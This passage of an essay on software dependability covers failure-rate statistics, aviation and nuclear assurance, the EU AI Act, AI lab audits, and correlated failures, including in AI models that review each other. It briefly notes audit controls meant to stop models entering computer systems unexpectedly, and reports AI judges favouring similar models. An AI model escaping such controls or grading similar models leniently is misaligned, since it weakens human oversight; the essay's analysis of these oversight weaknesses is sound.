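Ladkin, despite his doubts about very low failure rates, defended the statistical model in a 2016 paper with Littlewood, which Daniels and Tudor quote. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly the same circumstances recur. They argue that the model still applies because the order of inputs involves chance, so nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will arrive.

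*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes an observer who puts a ball into an urn each time the program runs, white for a success and black for a failure, and writes the run's input on the ball. After years of use, the urn contains a record of every run. If someone draws balls at random, replacing each one and stirring, the draws are Bernoulli trials, and the inputs on the balls drawn occur in the same proportions as in the original runs.

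The statistics apply to random draws from the record. To apply them to next year, an assessor also has to assume that next year's inputs will resemble such draws. For the program with the leap-year fault, the record contains no failures until February 29, however randomly the assessor samples it.

The commentary requires the program to start from the same state on every run, because memory from earlier runs could change its chance of success. This excludes the program with the counter. Daniels and Tudor concede that the Bernoulli assumption may be justified for a simple interlock that keeps no memory between demands, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much real software meets the conditions. A reactor protection system that engineers reset before each test is a good candidate, and assessors in the British nuclear industry have used the method successfully. A language model that answers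 separate requests without memory can come close to meeting the conditions, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks does not unless the tester clears them.

Annex D thus requires an average but does not address the causes of failure, since a failure-free record contains no failures to explain. It also assumes independence.

### Civil aviation

Civil aviation sets numerical targets for the functions of a whole aircraft, such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but no failure rate for software. Under the guidance document DO-178C, software has a level from A to E that depends on how serious its failure would be. The level determines how rigorously developers must write and check the software. Daniels and Tudor quote the document's warning that meeting a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The committee that wrote DO-178C had found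 no method of predicting software reliability whose results it trusted.

Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this approach falls far short of the assurance such targets need. Daniels and Tudor replied by citing nearly thirty years of service experience. About 27,000 commercial jets were flying when they wrote, and no aircraft in passenger service had been destroyed in an accident caused by software that met the guidance but implemented its requirements incorrectly.

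The last condition excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down, as specified, when a faulty sensor reported too steep an angle. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw partly because its software waited, as specified, for both main wheels to bear weight before it allowed full braking measures. These cases still count as failures under Avižienis and colleagues' definition.

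The record is still impressive, but it is itself a success rate, and it covers pilots, backup systems and maintenance as well as software. It is good evidence for all of these together, but weaker evidence for the software process alone. Daniels and Tudor would add more mathematical proof to that process, and Tudor's company sells tools for doing so. But they consider requirements the weak point, and proving that software meets its requirements can't show that the requirements are safe.

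### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but sets no particular number (European Commission, *Article 15*). The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*). Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. They therefore have to publish some kind of average, but the Act doesn't specify how confident they must be in it.

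Two requirements in Article 15 relate to how a system fails. High-risk systems must "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. The first requirement seems to concern changes over time rather than differences between runs. A program that misreads a random 1% of invoices every month performs consistently in this sense, even though nobody can predict which ones. The article does not require providers to explain individual failures.

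These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also moves machinery to separate rules, under which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements that apply by August 2, 2028.

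Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This is much more lenient than the nuclear practice of treating any changed program as new. A provider that regularly retrains a model will have to decide, and perhaps argue about, which updates are significant.

### Technical standards for AI

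Technical standards may eventually set the missing thresholds, but the existing ones mainly explain how to measure performance. The online guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* refers providers to ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers the performance of classification systems. Its replacement will also cover other tasks, including recommendations. The guide also cites ISO/IEC 25059 for a definition of robustness, but neither standard sets a threshold for providers to meet.

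For functional safety, ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024, a technical report on using AI in safety functions. Technical reports contain information rather than requirements, so no one can certify a product against this one. Under IEC 61508's approach to software, engineers can review a specification and the code written from it, but a trained network has no line of code that corresponds to "stop for school buses". If the evidence from development is weaker, more of the safety case has to rest on testing and the assumptions it requires.

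### The White House audits

Six companies have agreed to outside audits under an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls |
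| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are meant to monitor whether models are aligned in critical areas and to stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

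None of these commitments requires a success rate, a description of failure structure or an explanation of failures. An auditor could ask for all three, and the companies' own minimum standards might include them. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government's task force had also told AI companies to report incidents. Incident reports could help people find causes, but no one can calculate a failure rate from them unless the companies also disclose how many occasions for failure there were, a figure missing from Waymo's school-bus record.

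### Minimum thresholds for agents

Rabanser and colleagues come closest to asking for evidence of failure structure. They suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an AI agent from an isolated trial into real use. Safety would be a separate condition, not part of an average. They also want organisations to analyse incidents and use the results in deployment decisions, which would make the causes of failures part of the evidence. Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends "reliability certification before deployment", not just an assessment of what an agent can do.

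The requirements would be stricter for agents that act more independently. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable if it acts alone.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the thresholds to the organisation. For agents with high success rates, a threshold on pass^k, the chance of succeeding on every one of *k* attempts, would be more useful than one on the outcome consistency score. The researchers also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying problems, and that companies might use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

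### One certificate, worded two ways

Suppose a program reads the totals off invoices, and its certificate describes it only as "99.9% reliable". The buyer would not know whether this was the success rate observed in testing or a lower limit that the testers had established. Eight mistakes in 8,000 invoices give an observed success rate of 99.9%, but only about 41% confidence that the true rate is at least that high.

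A more useful certificate would be worded like this:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bound | The program misreads at most 1 invoice in 1,000. |
| Confidence | 99%. The program read 8,500 invoices once each and misread two, the most that the test plan allowed. This figure covers only chance in the choice of invoices. |
| Conditions of use | Version 4.2, on the tested servers, with no memory of earlier pages. The testers drew invoices at random from those the customer received in 2026. A new version or a different mix of invoices needs a new assessment. |
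| Failure structure | One mistake recurs every time: the program reads negative totals in brackets as positive. The other did not recur in 1,000 further readings of the same page. Two failures are too few to show whether mistakes cluster in time. All copies run the same model, so a second copy is not an independent check. |
| Unresolved failures | The fault with bracketed totals remains, and a clerk should read those invoices. Nobody has found the cause of the other mistake. |

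Both certificates could describe the same program and the same test, but the difference would matter to a wholesaler that receives many credit notes. If 2% of its invoices had negative totals in brackets, the program would misread at least 2% of all its invoices, twenty times the rate the short certificate suggests. A wholesaler with the longer certificate would know to send those invoices to a clerk.

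The line about the unexplained mistake is less directly useful, but it limits what the wholesaler can assume. A thousand correct rereadings give 95% confidence that the program now misreads that page less than 0.3% of the time, but they don't rule out a temporary server condition that could return and affect every page. The wholesaler could keep its own record of errors and look for days when they are unusually common.

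Learning this much about the two mistakes took about 1,100 extra readings, 100 for the bracketed total and 1,000 for the other page. That adds 13% to the number of readings in the test, not counting the time engineers spent looking for causes.

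## Should clustered failures lower a dependability rating?

The longer invoice certificate describes how a program's failures are arranged, but its headline figure depends only on how many there were. An assessor might want the arrangement to affect the figure too. Of the two programs that each read 99% of invoices correctly, the predictable one misreads every handwritten page, while the unpredictable one has a 1% chance of misreading any page. The assessor could lower the predictable program's rating because its failures are clustered in inputs, raise it for the same reason, or rate the two programs equally and describe the clustering separately.

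Both positions have good arguments. These conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on different assumptions about the kind of clustering and how people use the system.

### Bursts

The argument for a lower rating is that people and equipment can often absorb an isolated failure but not several at once, and that clustering makes several at once more likely even if the overall failure rate stays the same. If both premises are true, a system with clustered failures does more harm than one with the same success rate whose failures are spread out.

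Suppose a program sets the burner of a pottery kiln once a second and gets the setting wrong 1% of the time. The kiln changes temperature slowly, so one or two wrong settings in a row do no damage, but three crack the pots. If the failures are independent, the chance that three given consecutive settings are all wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the failures cluster, so that each has a 0.9 probability of being immediately followed by another, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 120.

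That figure counts a long burst several times, because a burst of ten contains eight overlapping triples. Counting the bursts that reach three failures is more useful. A burst begins about once in 1,000 cycles and has an 81% chance of lasting that long, so the pots crack about once every 21 minutes of operation, compared with about once every 12 days if failures were independent. A more tolerant kiln would not help much, since even one that could survive nine wrong settings in a row would crack its pots about every 43 minutes.

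Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, define the failure of a control system by what its software does over successive runs, because the equipment it controls can usually tolerate short bursts of errors. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1995), in *Dependability models for iterative software considering correlation between successive inputs*, also allow for missions that fail because of repeated errors, none of which would have been fatal alone.

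The argument does not hold if a single failure can ruin the whole mission. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, consider missions in which one failed run makes all the other runs worthless. The table compares the two kinds of tolerance for a mission of 100 demands, with a 1% failure rate throughout.

| Chance of completing the mission | Independent failures | Clustered in time (λ = 0.9) |
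|---|---|---|
| If any failure ruins it | 37% | 90% |
| If only three failures in a row ruin it | 99.99% | 92% |

When any failure is fatal, the clustered system does much better because its failures are concentrated in fewer missions. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi conclude the opposite about such missions, but they fix the chance of a failure after a success and let the overall failure rate rise. If that chance is 1% and λ is 0.9, the system fails on about 9% of demands. Most of the harm they attribute to clustering therefore comes from the additional failures.

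Salako and Zhao showed that clustering in time also makes a clean test record weaker evidence. That is a reason to have less confidence in the rating rather than to lower it.

### Copies that fail together

Backups can also compensate for isolated failures. For example, two separately written programs control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. The crew can then use backup procedures. But comparing the outputs cannot catch a mistake if both programs make the same one.

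*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the experiment that Butler and Finelli later cited against majority voting. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

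Across a million further tests, six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded 99.03% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one version. For example, several programmers forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form an angle and still lie on a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that they are useless.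 They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, and accepted 48 versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. They then tried a majority vote in every possible group of three versions. Voting cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed.

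This is a substantial benefit, and Ron and colleagues regard it as evidence that the technique is useful. But if the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures per million. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought none of their shared faults came from it. The two teams used the same specification, so they may disagree about what counts as a weakness.

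Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote among five versions raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That share was below 30% when all the versions came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

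### Models that check each other

An AI model that checks another model's work is also a kind of backup, and it is less useful if the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after accounting for shared developers.

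Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend in 130 models. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracy whose mistakes are independent. Suppose that two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers and found that κ was higher among more capable models.

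They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and another kind of AI judge made correlated errors, even when the researchers used each vendor's more advanced version.

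Suppose a reviewing model answers each multiple-choice question itself and accepts another model's answer if the two answers match. The reviewer is wrong on 10% of questions. If the two models' mistakes are independent, and they choose at random among three wrong options, the reviewer will accept about 3% of the first model's mistakes. If the reviewer is instead wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will accept 30%.

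The studies by Kim and Goel used mainly multiple-choice questions and tested models that are now old, so the size of the effect may differ for current models writing longer answers. The direction of the trend is still a reason to test a model and its reviewer together.

This justifies a lower rating for the combined system than multiplying the separate failure rates would suggest, but not for a single copy used alone. Marking down each copy would penalise buyers who need only one, and it would still not show other buyers how often the copies fail together.

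### The same people

Failures can also cluster on particular users. Suppose a service handles 100 requests for each of 1,000 people and fails on 1% of them. If the failures are scattered, the average person experiences one and hardly anyone experiences more than five. If they are concentrated, the service may fail every time for ten people and never for anyone else. Both cases involve about 1,000 failures, but many people would consider the concentrated failures worse. For example, a few shortfalls that the Post Office would barely notice could ruin one subpostmaster.

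Kim and colleagues studied this concern in hiring by having 20 language models rate how well real résumés matched real job descriptions, then simulating firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When the firms used language models, about 20% got none, even though the firms did not all use the same model. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, because some applicants were unsuitable for the job.

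However, concentration can have benefits. In another simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so at most 30 could be hired. When every firm used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs they ranked higher on average, because the applicants the model favoured received several offers and could choose among them. That average excludes the people who were not hired, so it does not settle whether it is fair for the same applicants to be rejected by every firm.

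### Failures that people can see coming

An assessor could argue for a higher rating because failures confined to a recognisable set of inputs are easier to prevent. To prevent them, somebody must recognise those inputs before the system acts on them, and a person or another system must be able to handle them better. Both conditions hold for the predictable invoice program if the office can identify handwriting and employs a careful clerk.

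The office can raise its success rate without identifying every handwritten invoice. Suppose a simple rule recognises 80% of them and sends those to the clerk, who reads them all correctly. If 100 of 10,000 invoices are handwritten, the clerk receives 80 and the program misreads the other 20, so the office's success rate rises from 99% to 99.8%. If the rule also wrongly flags 1% of the printed invoices, the clerk has to read another 99, but still reads less than 2% of all the invoices.

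With the unpredictable program, the clerk can't tell which invoices to check. Checking 80 at random would prevent, on average, less than one of the program's 100 mistakes. To reduce the mistakes to 20, the clerk would have to check 8,000 invoices. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar comparison with safety engineering, where a system that fails in known ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Many safety systems switch to a restricted mode when they become too uncertain, but they need a warning sign to trigger the switch.

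An organisation can also restrict where or when people use a system. The Austin school district asked for a restriction on Waymo's cars during school travel hours. The district could define this restriction without predicting which bus a car would pass illegally, but such a restriction also excludes a great deal of safe driving.

Failures clustered in time can also be easier to control, if somebody notices them quickly. When λ is 0.9, the average burst contains ten failures. An operator who detects the first and switches to a working backup until the burst ends prevents the other nine, which reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. The crew of the second Qantas A330 did something similar when they switched off the faulty unit's air data. Switching to a backup after an isolated failure prevents almost no failures, because the next one is no more likely than before.

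A higher rating is justified only if these precautions are in place. An undiscovered fault region is no easier to avoid than scattered failures. The recognition rule also needs its own test. If it identifies 80 out of 100 randomly chosen handwritten invoices, the office can be 95% confident only that it recognises at least about 72% of handwritten invoices overall. The success rate could then be 99.72% instead of 99.8%.

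### Voting favours scattered failures

It would be wrong to conclude that clustering in inputs is always better, because repeated attempts are an effective protection against scattered failures. Suppose the office has each program read every invoice three times and accepts an answer that at least two readings share. With the unpredictable program, two or more readings are wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

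The success rate therefore rises to at least 99.97%. It could be slightly higher, because two wrong readings may give different totals, and the office would then know to check the page. The predictable program makes the same mistake three times, so voting does not help.

| Arrangement | Predictable program | Unpredictable program |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 99% | 99% |
| Clerk reads 80 invoices in 10,000, chosen by the handwriting rule or at random | 99.8% | 99.01% |
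| Two-out-of-three vote | 99% | 99.97% |

The handwriting rule would have to recognise about 97% of handwritten invoices, instead of 80%, to match the vote's success rate. But the vote triples the number of readings, while the rule leaves only a small pile of pages for the clerk. The better choice depends on the cost of another reading compared with the clerk's time, and on how much the office would lose from each remaining mistake.

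To use the vote, the office must also compare the answers before acting on them, which is easy with invoice totals but often impossible with an agent's actions.

Most real systems have both consistent and scattered failures. Suppose half of a program's mistakes are on pages it always misreads and the other half are scattered. A vote would raise its success rate only from 99% to about 99.5%, because the consistent mistakes would remain. The experiments on averaging AI answers found the same limit. The limit would also apply to the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests, because most of its failures would recur on a rerun.

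### When only the rate matters

The argument for leaving the rating alone is simplest when every failure does the same amount of harm, whatever other failures occur. If a system handles *n* demands with failure rate *f*, and each failure does harm *h*, the expected harm is

*n* · *f* · *h*.

In Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi's measure for systems in which every successful run counts, the expected number of successful runs over a long period is the total number of runs multiplied by the overall success rate. This does not assume that failures are independent, because the expected total of several quantities is always the sum of their expected values.

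Suppose each misread invoice costs £5 to correct. An office that processes 10,000 invoices a month should expect to spend £500 a month on corrections with either invoice program, whether or not the failures come in bursts. Bursts make the monthly cost vary more. Its standard deviation is about £50 if failures are independent and about £215 if λ is 0.9. A large company can ignore this difference, but it matters to a small one that runs out of money after a bad month. In that case the harm isn't proportional to the amount spent, because the £5 that uses up the company's money does far more damage than those before it.

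The calculation also requires a stable mix of invoices, because the predictable program's *f* depends on that mix. An assessor who knows only that between 1% and 3% of invoices will be handwritten can promise 97% success for the predictable program and 99% for the unpredictable one. The lower promise is justified, but the assessor can calculate it from the worst expected mix, with no additional penalty for clustering.

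The assessor can treat the kiln the same way. The potter needs a steady temperature, so in Avižienis and colleagues' terms an isolated wrong setting is only an error, which the kiln absorbs, but three in a row cause a failure. If the assessor counts failures of the service, clustering of wrong settings already raises the failure rate, so lowering the rating again for clustering would count the same harm twice.

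This approach can also justify a higher rating. The predictable program and the clerk together succeed 99.8% of the time, and a vote among three readings by the unpredictable program succeeds at least 99.97% of the time. In each case, the assessor rates the whole system, including the clerk or the vote, and can test it directly.

An assessor who does not know how buyers will use a program would do better to leave its rating unchanged and report the clustering separately, because any fixed adjustment would mislead some buyers. Cutting a 99% rating to 97% because of bursts would hardly warn the potter, and would wrongly lower the rating for someone whose missions fail after any single error. Rabanser and colleagues report their reliability metrics separately from accuracy, and note that safety engineers also assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences.

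One objection is that many buyers will look only at the headline figure. A mandatory warning would help, and where a use is common, the assessor could publish a rating for that use. A blanket deduction would be easier to notice, but buyers couldn't tell from it what to do differently.

Failures that fall on the same people are harder to handle this way. The assessor could define failure as letting down any person more than five times in 100 requests, but choosing that limit means making a moral judgement about how many failures one person should have to bear. Reporting the distribution at least lets the people affected question that judgement, whereas an adjusted percentage would hide it.

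On this view, an office with a clerk, a dependable way to recognise handwriting and a stable mix of customers has good reason to prefer the predictable program. An office that has no clerk but can read every invoice three times should prefer the unpredictable one. In other cases, the following conditions determine whether clustering is a disadvantage.

| Condition | Clustering is a disadvantage if | Clustering is harmless or useful if |
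|---|---|---|
| Kind of clustering | Failures come in bursts and the service can absorb only isolated ones, or they affect several copies or the same people. | Failures share recognisable inputs, or they come in bursts and any single failure would ruin the mission. |
| Recognisability | Nobody can identify the dangerous inputs or conditions before the system acts. | Somebody can identify them in time, and a person or another system can take over. |
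| Redundancy | The backup is another run or copy that makes the same mistakes. | The backup succeeds where the main system fails, or the use needs no backup. |
| Whether harm adds up | Several failures together do more harm than the same number apart. | Each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, or the first one does all the damage. |
| Stability of use | The inputs that cause failure may become more common. | The mix of inputs is stable, or the organisation can keep the dangerous ones out. |
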